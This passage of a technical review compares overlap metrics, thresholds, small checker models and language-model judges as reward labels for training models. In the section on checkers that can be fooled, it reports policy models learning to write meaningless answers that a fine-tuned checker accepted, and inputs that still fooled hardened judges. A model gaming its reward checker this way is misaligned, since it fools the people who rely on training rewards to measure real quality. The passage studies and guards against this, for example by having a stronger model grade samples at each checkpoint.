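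The quality of the references may explain both sets of results. The Reddit references were single summaries by ordinary users, and the best model wrote better ones. Most references for the chatbot answers came from models much newer than the chatbots, whose conversations date from 2023. When Chang and colleagues used a weak model's references instead, BLEU lost its advantage over length, much as ROUGE had on Reddit.

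The tasks probably matter too. A Reddit summary had at most 48 tokens, and two summaries of one post will mostly mention the same people and events. Stiennon and colleagues also note that ROUGE scores hardly change when a summary's sentences are out of order. Chatbot answers can differ in more obvious ways, for example in language, format or completeness, and these differences change many words at once.

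No experiment separates these causes. The most useful test would be to have a strong current model write new references for the Reddit posts and then recompute ROUGE's agreement with the original labellers.

### Training with BLEU as the reward

Chang and colleagues then trained three models with GRPO, using BLEU as the reward. From a pool of 50,000 prompts they took the 5,000 on which the starting model's responses had the lowest BLEU. The references came from an existing dataset, and people had written a little under half of those in the pool. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded the results on four tests of instruction following. These are the averages, out of 100:

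| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitating the references, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The models clearly learned something from BLEU rewards, because random rewards, which can improve mathematics scores, did almost nothing for the larger Qwen model here and harmed the smaller one. Training with BLEU came close to training with the reward model in two cases and was 2.4 points behind in the third.

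The last row weakens the case for using BLEU as a reward. Anyone who can compute BLEU already has the references and could train on them directly. Doing so for the same number of steps gave a better average than the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and nearly the same average on Llama. Training on the references did worse in the paper's main results (40.0 for Qwen2.5-7B), but with only one pass through the data and far fewer steps. An exactly fair comparison is impossible, as Chang and colleagues say, because a GRPO step also involves generating and scoring responses.

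The choice of references had a large effect here too. In smaller runs on 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3 with the dataset's own references, 42.4 with Claude's and 34.6 with Gemini's. The score with Gemini's references was practically the same as the starting score. Length may again be the reason, since Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens and the model was limited to 512 during training.

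Agreement with users was a poor guide to which references would work best. Across five reference models, agreement correlated with the trained model's score at 0.34. Chang and colleagues call this moderately strong, but with only five models it could easily be chance. References from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model than Claude, led to a score of 41.9, only half a point lower than Claude's.

### The human evaluation

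A language model's grades could miss the kind of damage that Stiennon and colleagues saw when they selected by ROUGE, so Chang and colleagues compared 120 pairs of responses by hand. Each pair had one response from the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B and one from the version trained with the reward model. The two annotators were co-authors of the paper, but they had not helped set up the task or seen any outputs beforehand. They did not know which model had written each response, and they could declare a tie.

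The paper reports that one annotator judged the BLEU response at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%, with every tie counted in BLEU's favour. Both annotators expressed a preference in 63 of the 120 pairs, and Cohen's kappa for those pairs was only 0.34.

Given the same numbers, at least one annotator must have chosen the reward model's response more often than BLEU's. The first annotator chose the reward model's response in 39 comparisons and the second in 57. At least one annotator must have declared a tie in each of the 57 pairs without two clear preferences. If the second annotator declared more than six ties, that annotator chose BLEU's response fewer than 57 times. If the second declared six or fewer, the first declared at least 51, and so chose BLEU's response at most 30 times, compared with 39 for the reward model's.

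The evaluation rules out a severe failure, but it is too small, and its results too uncertain, to show that the two rewards are equally good. A replication that uses independent annotators and reports wins and ties separately would be more convincing.

The models also showed little sign of having learned to exploit BLEU. After BLEU training, the larger Qwen model began 27% of its responses with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so the habit could hardly have raised its score much. An automatic fact-checker scored the BLEU-trained model's claims higher than the other model's on two of three question sets and about the same on the third.

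Passing that check does not mean an answer is right. When asked the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka and described her as still alive in October 2023, although she had died the year before. Most of the claims in the response still passed, including several about the world wars she had lived through.

### Why ranking is easier than labelling

None of these experiments used a good-or-bad label. Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries of the same post. Chang and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, both to measure agreement and to train with GRPO. Using a threshold to label responses good or bad requires comparing responses to different prompts on one scale, which is much harder.

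The two examples from Chatbot Arena show the difficulty:

| Prompt | BLEU of preferred response | BLEU of other response | Thresholds that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this advice fraudulent? | 0.087 | 0.027 | above 0.027, up to 0.087 |
| World population in two languages | 0.18 | 0.10 | above 0.10, up to 0.18 |

BLEU scores the better response higher in both pairs, but no single threshold separates the better response from the worse one in both. A threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 would label all four responses bad, and a threshold of 0.09 would label the better answer about fraud bad and the worse answer about population good.

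A simple model shows how much accuracy this can cost. Let the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ be

$$s(x,y) = b_x + g\,t + \varepsilon,$$

where $t$ is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, $g$ is the average effect of quality on the score, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The term $b_x$ is the same for every response to a prompt. It is high when the reference is about the right length and there are few ways to word an answer, and low when the reference is very long or many wordings would do. Let its standard deviation across prompts be $\tau$, and let both $b_x$ and $\varepsilon$ follow a normal distribution.

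In a comparison of a good and a bad response to one prompt, $b_x$ cancels. A threshold halfway between the average good and bad scores has to cope with it. The chances of a correct result are

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right), \qquad P(\text{label}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{2\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $g = 0.92\sigma$, the ranking is right 74% of the time, about the rate that BLEU achieved with five references. The labels are less accurate, and the loss depends on how much the prompts differ:

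| Variation between prompts | Correct rankings | Correct labels | Youden's index $J$ of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\tau = 0$) | 74% | 68% | 0.35 |
| $\tau = \sigma$ | 74% | 63% | 0.25 |
| $\tau = 2\sigma$ | 74% | 58% | 0.16 |
| $\tau = 3\sigma$ | 74% | 56% | 0.12 |

The model assumes that every pair contains one good and one bad response, which makes labels look better than they would in practice. On Chatbot Arena, both answers in a pair may be good, or both may be useless.

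GRPO avoids the problem because it compares responses only within a group, so $b_x$ cancels there too. In a group of just the two answers about fraud, the scores of 0.087 and 0.027 would give advantages of +1 and −1.

In runs on 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 after training on the prompts where its initial BLEU was lowest, 40.7 after training on random prompts, and 33.4 after training on those where its initial BLEU was highest. A fixed threshold would probably have rejected nearly every response to the lowest-BLEU prompts, which were the most useful for training. With such labels, most groups would have had identical rewards and no gradient. KTO would have treated the rejected responses as negative examples, including the best ones in each group.

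*BLEUBERI* provides good evidence for using BLEU to compare responses when the references are strong and of a suitable length, but not for using it to label responses good or bad.

### BLEU in translation today

Translation researchers have the longest experience with BLEU, and many now advise against it. Chang and colleagues cite a series of critical studies, including a 2022 comparison of translation metrics by Freitag and colleagues with "Stop using BLEU" in its title. Newer metrics that learn from human ratings have largely replaced BLEU, but the field's main competition still relies on human evaluation. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published a ranking based on automatic metrics only as a provisional aid to participants. Human evaluation was to decide the official ranking.

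They warn that the automatic ranking may favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose among them, the same kind of selection that Stiennon and colleagues tested with ROUGE. Choosing outputs by a metric, or something similar to it, can raise a system's score more than its quality.

BLEU can still save some human work if people correct its errors. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, estimate the difference in quality between two translation systems from a small set of human scores and a large set of metric scores. They take the average difference in metric scores on the sentences that nobody has rated, then use the rated sentences to measure and remove the metric's bias. When there are many more unrated sentences than rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is approximately

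$$\rho^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the metric's and the raters' score differences for the two systems, sentence by sentence. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the ratings, and one of 0.6 saves 36%.

On six sets of translations from 2022 to 2024, combining BLEU with human scores gave more precise estimates than using human scores alone, but MetricX, a learned metric, helped much more. Without correction from human scores, even good metrics were unreliable. Gao and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals from the scores of GEMBA alone, a metric based on a language model, and only about 30% of the intervals contained the true difference.

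Their results also show the value of comparing outputs for the same input. The variance of the estimated difference between the two systems is 16% to 181% higher, depending on the dataset, when raters score them on different sentences than when they score both on the same ones. Some sentences are harder to translate than others, and comparing outputs for the same sentence removes that effect, just as it removes $b_x$ from an overlap score.

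The human correction applies only to the average over many sentences. It can show how much BLEU overrates a system, but not which of that system's translations BLEU has overrated, so it cannot fix the labels on individual responses.

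## Inexpensive ways to make the labels more accurate

To correct individual labels, a builder has to change the rule that produces them or check them against a second judgment. Some of these changes take almost no extra compute, while others require running a language model alongside training.

### Fixing the comparison program

Many false rejections come from the settings of the program that compares answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of four configurations of popular mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on forms of answer the checker was meant to handle. Overlap metrics have the same weakness, and a few lines of code to handle commas and units would prevent some of their errors.

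Extra rules can also be too lenient. The same audit found a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A builder should therefore test each new rule on wrong answers as well as right ones.

Another free change is to have the model put its final answer in a marked box, as models do on math problems, and score only what is in the box. The model can then explain its answer at any length without lowering its score.

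### Choosing the threshold from a labelled sample

A few hundred human labels are enough to choose a threshold from data instead of using a conventional one. Suppose people judge 200 of a model's responses and find 120 acceptable. In the table below, the first three columns group these invented responses by overlap score, and the last three show how many errors would result from setting the threshold at the bottom of each row's score range.

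| Score | Acceptable | Unacceptable | False rejections | False acceptances | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 8 | 36 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 16 | 20 | 8 | 44 | 52 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 46 | 14 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 26 | 5 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 24 | 5 | 96 | 5 | 101 |

A threshold of 0.1 gives the fewest errors. If a false rejection is four times as harmful as a false acceptance, 0.05 is better, with a weighted error total of 76 compared with 120 at 0.1. If a false acceptance is four times as harmful as a false rejection, 0.3 is best, with a total of 110 compared with 120 at 0.1.

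The sample is large enough to rule out some thresholds but not others. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 labels 60 more responses as bad, but 46 of them are acceptable, so the change is clearly a mistake if both kinds of error count equally. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.1 corrects 20 labels and makes 16 wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In Valjakka and colleagues' data, thresholds chosen on 200 answers per model produced 258 errors on 900 new answers, compared with 245 for the best possible thresholds, chosen using all the labels. More human labels would therefore have reduced errors only slightly. The remaining errors come from the metric, and no single threshold per model can remove them.

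The best threshold depends on how long the answers are, because a longer answer scores lower for the same number of words shared with the reference. At a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.07, an answer that contains a two-word reference fails if it is longer than 55 words. At 0.03, the limit is 131 words. This is probably why the best threshold was lowest for Mistral-7B, which wrote longer answers than the other two models.

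Training also changes the length of the model's answers. If the model learns to answer in five words, a single word shared with a two-word reference gives a score of 0.29, so a threshold of 0.07 would accept almost any answer that has a word in common with the reference. The builder therefore needs to label a fresh sample from time to time.

The best threshold can also change when the length stays the same. If the number of acceptable responses in the example doubled and the distribution of their scores stayed the same, a threshold of 0.05 would produce 60 errors and a threshold of 0.1 would produce 72. Choosing the threshold with the highest $J$ avoids this shift, because $J$ depends only on the two error rates.

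### Leaving out middling scores

A builder could also label only the responses with high or low scores and discard the rest. BlenderBot 3x's developers did this with a classifier, but there is little direct evidence about doing it with overlap scores. The table of repairs in Gupta and Joshi's survey does not list it.

In the example above, discarding scores from 0.05 to 0.1 would reduce the share of wrong labels from 24% to 20%. Discarding scores from 0.3 to 0.5, which are closer to the middle of the scale, would leave 44% of the remaining labels wrong, compared with 40% for a single threshold of 0.3. The method helps only if the discarded range is where acceptable and unacceptable responses are hardest to tell apart, and finding that range requires a labelled sample.

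The entailment classifier's scores on Valjakka and colleagues' answers show the same problem in real data. With a single threshold of 0.01, 34% of the labels are wrong. Discarding the answers that score between 0.01 and 0.5 raises that share to 38%, because most of the discarded answers were acceptable and the single threshold had labelled those correctly.

### More and better references

Because the program keeps the best score, adding a reference can only change labels from bad to good. This reduces false rejections but may add false acceptances. On chatbot answers, using five strong references instead of one raised BLEU's agreement with users by about two points. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers also "helped only slightly" in a method that rewards a model for the probability it gives to the reference answer.

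Removing bad references may matter more. Wan and colleagues had a language model check questions and their references for unclear wording, wrong answers and missing alternatives. One question asked where in Thailand *The Beach* was filmed, and the only reference was the island of Koh Phi Phi, though the crew also filmed in Phuket and Bangkok. After this check, the researchers discarded 62% of the question-reference pairs from their original training sources and 39% of those from a harder source.

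This requires one check per question, or about 24,000 checks here, whereas their main training runs graded about 164,000 attempts. The agent trained on the cleaned data did better, but Wan and colleagues had also selected questions of suitable difficulty, so the experiment does not show how much the cleaning contributed. A study in Gupta and Joshi's survey gives clearer support. It found that when the references were wrong, rechecking them was the only remedy that worked.

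### A second check of rejected responses

Exact match and rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so a second opinion is useful mainly on the answers they reject. Suppose the first check has a false acceptance rate $a$ and a false rejection rate $r$. A second checker looks only at the rejected responses, rescues a share $h$ of the acceptable ones and wrongly accepts a share $w$ of the others. The change in $J$ is

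$$rh - (1-a)\,w.$$

If the first check rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, a second checker that rescues 60% of the false rejections improves $J$ only if $w$, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is below 6%. If the first check rejects 50% of correct answers, as some do in general science, the limit on $w$ rises to 30%. A second check can't fix ROUGE-L at a very low threshold, because most of the errors there are false acceptances and the second check runs only on rejected answers.

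*TinyV*, whose audit found that more than 38% of one checker's rejections were false, also introduces a small model to make this second check. Xu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it in three steps:

1. They collected rejected answers from the audit, with the verdicts of larger language models.
2. They had a 72-billion-parameter model write more answers that a rule might wrongly reject, such as a rounded decimal in place of a fraction, and had language models check these too.
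3. They trained the small model on 159,000 of the resulting 638,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half incorrect. It sees the question, the reference and the response's final answer, and replies "True" or "False".

During reinforcement learning, the small model ran only when the rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, rejected an answer, and it added about 6% to the time per training step. A version of the model that wrote out an analysis before its verdict gave similar results, but training took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

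The second check should help most early in training. At one point in a separate run on difficult questions, Prime Verifier found no correct response to 50% of the questions, while language models found none for only 35%. The other 15% each had at least one correct response, but GRPO could learn nothing from them because Prime Verifier had marked every response wrong.

Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with GRPO on 5,000 questions known to cause false rejections:

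| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the gain is on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues assembled because Prime Verifier had rejected correct answers to them. On the other three tests, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. These three tests may understate the benefit, because Prime Verifier graded them. Training with TinyV does less to encourage a model to write answers in the forms that Prime Verifier recognises, so Prime Verifier may reject more of that model's correct answers. HardVerify-Math avoids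 this problem because language models graded it.

The benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary training questions, which cause fewer false rejections. Leaving out questions whose answers are hard to check takes even fewer resources, but Qwen2.5-7B scored only 53.0% on HardVerify-Math after training on 5,000 questions with easily checked answers.

Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues do not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. Without that rate, we can't use the formula for $J$ to calculate how much the labels improved. A model trained for longer might also learn to produce wrong answers that TinyV accepts.

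### When the second checker can be fooled

Huang and colleagues tested the same arrangement, which they call a hybrid checker, with several models as the second checker. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model with no special training for checking. On answers to the DeepscaleR problems, adding it to the Hugging Face checker cut the share of correct answers rejected from 6.5% to 3.2%, but raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 0.5% to 1.4%. Training took 25.7% longer, a much larger increase than TinyV's, probably because this model writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

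They also fine-tuned that model to check answers better. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, the model correctly accepted 62% of the correct ones after fine-tuning, up from 49% before, but it did worse in training. The first two rows of the table give average scores on six mathematics tests, and the third gives the score on a graduate-level science test.

| Training questions | Before training | Rules only | Hybrid, not exploited | Hybrid with their fine-tuned checker |
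|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| General science | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

In all three runs with the fine-tuned checker, the model learned to write meaningless answers that the checker accepted. On DeepscaleR this began after about 450 steps. The training reward jumped, while GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers became much less favorable. The checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers had not predicted this, because that set contained few such answers.

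Fine-tuning does not always create this weakness. The hybrid in the last two rows, which was not exploited, used a checker that another group had fine-tuned. Whether a checker writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict may matter more. xVerify, another fine-tuned checker, gives only the verdict. When Huang and colleagues tested misleading answers, xVerify's two versions accepted about 1% or fewer of each main type, whereas the checker they had fine-tuned accepted up to 35%. In a training run with the larger version of xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts. xVerify and Huang's checker also differ in size and training data, so the comparison does not prove that direct verdicts are the reason. TinyV also answers directly, which may protect it, but nobody seems to have tested it with misleading answers.

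Training a judge on known tricks helps only partly. In Gupta and Joshi's experiment, it reduced the average number of wrong acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse they had caused. A new search still found inputs that fooled the improved judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Huang and colleagues' safeguard is therefore worth copying. They had a stronger model grade a sample of answers at each checkpoint. If the training reward rises but the stronger model's grades do not, the builder can stop the run.

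### Telling a judge what counts as an error

A language model can also judge every response, and so catch false acceptances as well as false rejections. But its prompt has to define a bad answer correctly. Valjakka and colleagues gave seven models two prompts and compared the models' verdicts with the human labels on the 900 answers. In the first prompt, they asked the models to judge faithfulness to the reference. In the second, they asked for factual correctness and specified that information missing from the reference was not an error unless it was false.

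For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the second prompt raised agreement with the annotator on Llama-3-8B's answers from a kappa of 0.31 to 0.78. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 went only from 0.71 to 0.76, because it had mostly accepted correct additions under the first prompt too. These are the error counts over all 900 answers, 499 of which were acceptable:

| Judge | False rejections, first prompt | False acceptances, first prompt | False rejections, second prompt | False acceptances, second prompt |
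|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 48 | 95 | 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

As a judge, GPT-5.4 made 385 errors with the first prompt and 123 with the second, compared with 258 for ROUGE-L with a tuned threshold. With the second prompt, GPT-5.4 made fewer errors than ROUGE-L because it had fewer false acceptances (47 compared with 195), although it had slightly more false rejections (76 compared with 63).

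The second prompt was also longer and included a series of yes-or-no questions, which might have caused the improvement. To separate the two explanations, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short version of the second prompt and a structured version of the first, then tested all four with GPT-5-mini:

| Definition of an error | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Anything the reference does not support | 0.41 | 0.31 |
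| A contradiction or a false detail | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The definition accounted for nearly all the difference in kappa. Extra structure changed kappa little with the better definition and lowered it with the other. A builder can therefore get most of the benefit by adding one sentence to a short prompt. This control used only GPT-5-mini, but changing the definition had a similar effect on most of the other judges.

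The exception was Llama-3-8B, which became too lenient. It accepted 260 of the 401 unacceptable answers under the second prompt, although it had passed a six-question test on the rule. Long answers were also harder to judge. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. Asking the model for a short final answer should therefore help a judge as well as an overlap metric.

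### Training on a judge's verdicts

More accurate labels do not always produce a better model, so it is important to compare models trained on each reward. Wan and colleagues did this for their search agent, with three runs per reward. Agents trained on the verdicts of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, an inexpensive model, did much better than agents trained on token F1, though the paper shows the difference only as curves, without a number. They did not train an agent on exact match, and their F1 reward had no threshold, so the experiment does not directly test good-or-bad labels based on overlap metrics.

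The evaluation used Gemini-2.5-Flash, which costs five times as much as the training judge. The two models agreed on 97.6% of 1,176 answers. Wan and colleagues examined the 28 disagreements and found that the cheaper model was wrong in 15 and the more expensive one in 13. Two related models may share mistakes that an agent could learn to exploit, which would inflate its score. But a manual check of 100 of the evaluator's verdicts showed strong agreement, and training with GPT-5-Nano, from another company, worked about as well.

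Inexpensive judges may be enough here because the questions have short, definite answers and the judge sees the reference answer. Wan and colleagues say open-ended questions, for which nobody can list all the good answers, would be much harder.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a builder can leave the labels alone and adjust the reward. When errors are random, the corrected reward

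$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\text{label} - a}{J}$$

averages 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for unacceptable ones. For example, with $a = 0.1$ and $r = 0.3$, $J$ is 0.6, so a good label becomes 1.5 and a bad one becomes −0.17. A small $J$ makes these rewards very noisy. GRPO would also cancel the correction when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so researchers apply it after that step.

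Gupta and Joshi describe a variant that needs only the false rejection rate. During training, it sends about 10% of the rejected responses to a small checking model. Suppose a rule accepts 600 responses and rejects 400. If the small model marks 10 of the 40 sampled responses as correct, about 100 of the 400 rejections were false, and the false rejection rate is about 100/700, or 14%. This calculation assumes that all 600 accepted responses are correct, which is reasonable for a strict mathematics checker but not for ROUGE-L with a low threshold.

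In a test with artificial false rejections that depended on the answer's format, this variant scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real checkers, the corrections scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a rule-based reward. They failed when the wrong references matched the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested them on false acceptances that a model can learn to exploit. An overlap metric's errors depend on length and wording, so a single pair of error rates describes them poorly. The correction would still reward a short wrong answer more than a long correct one.
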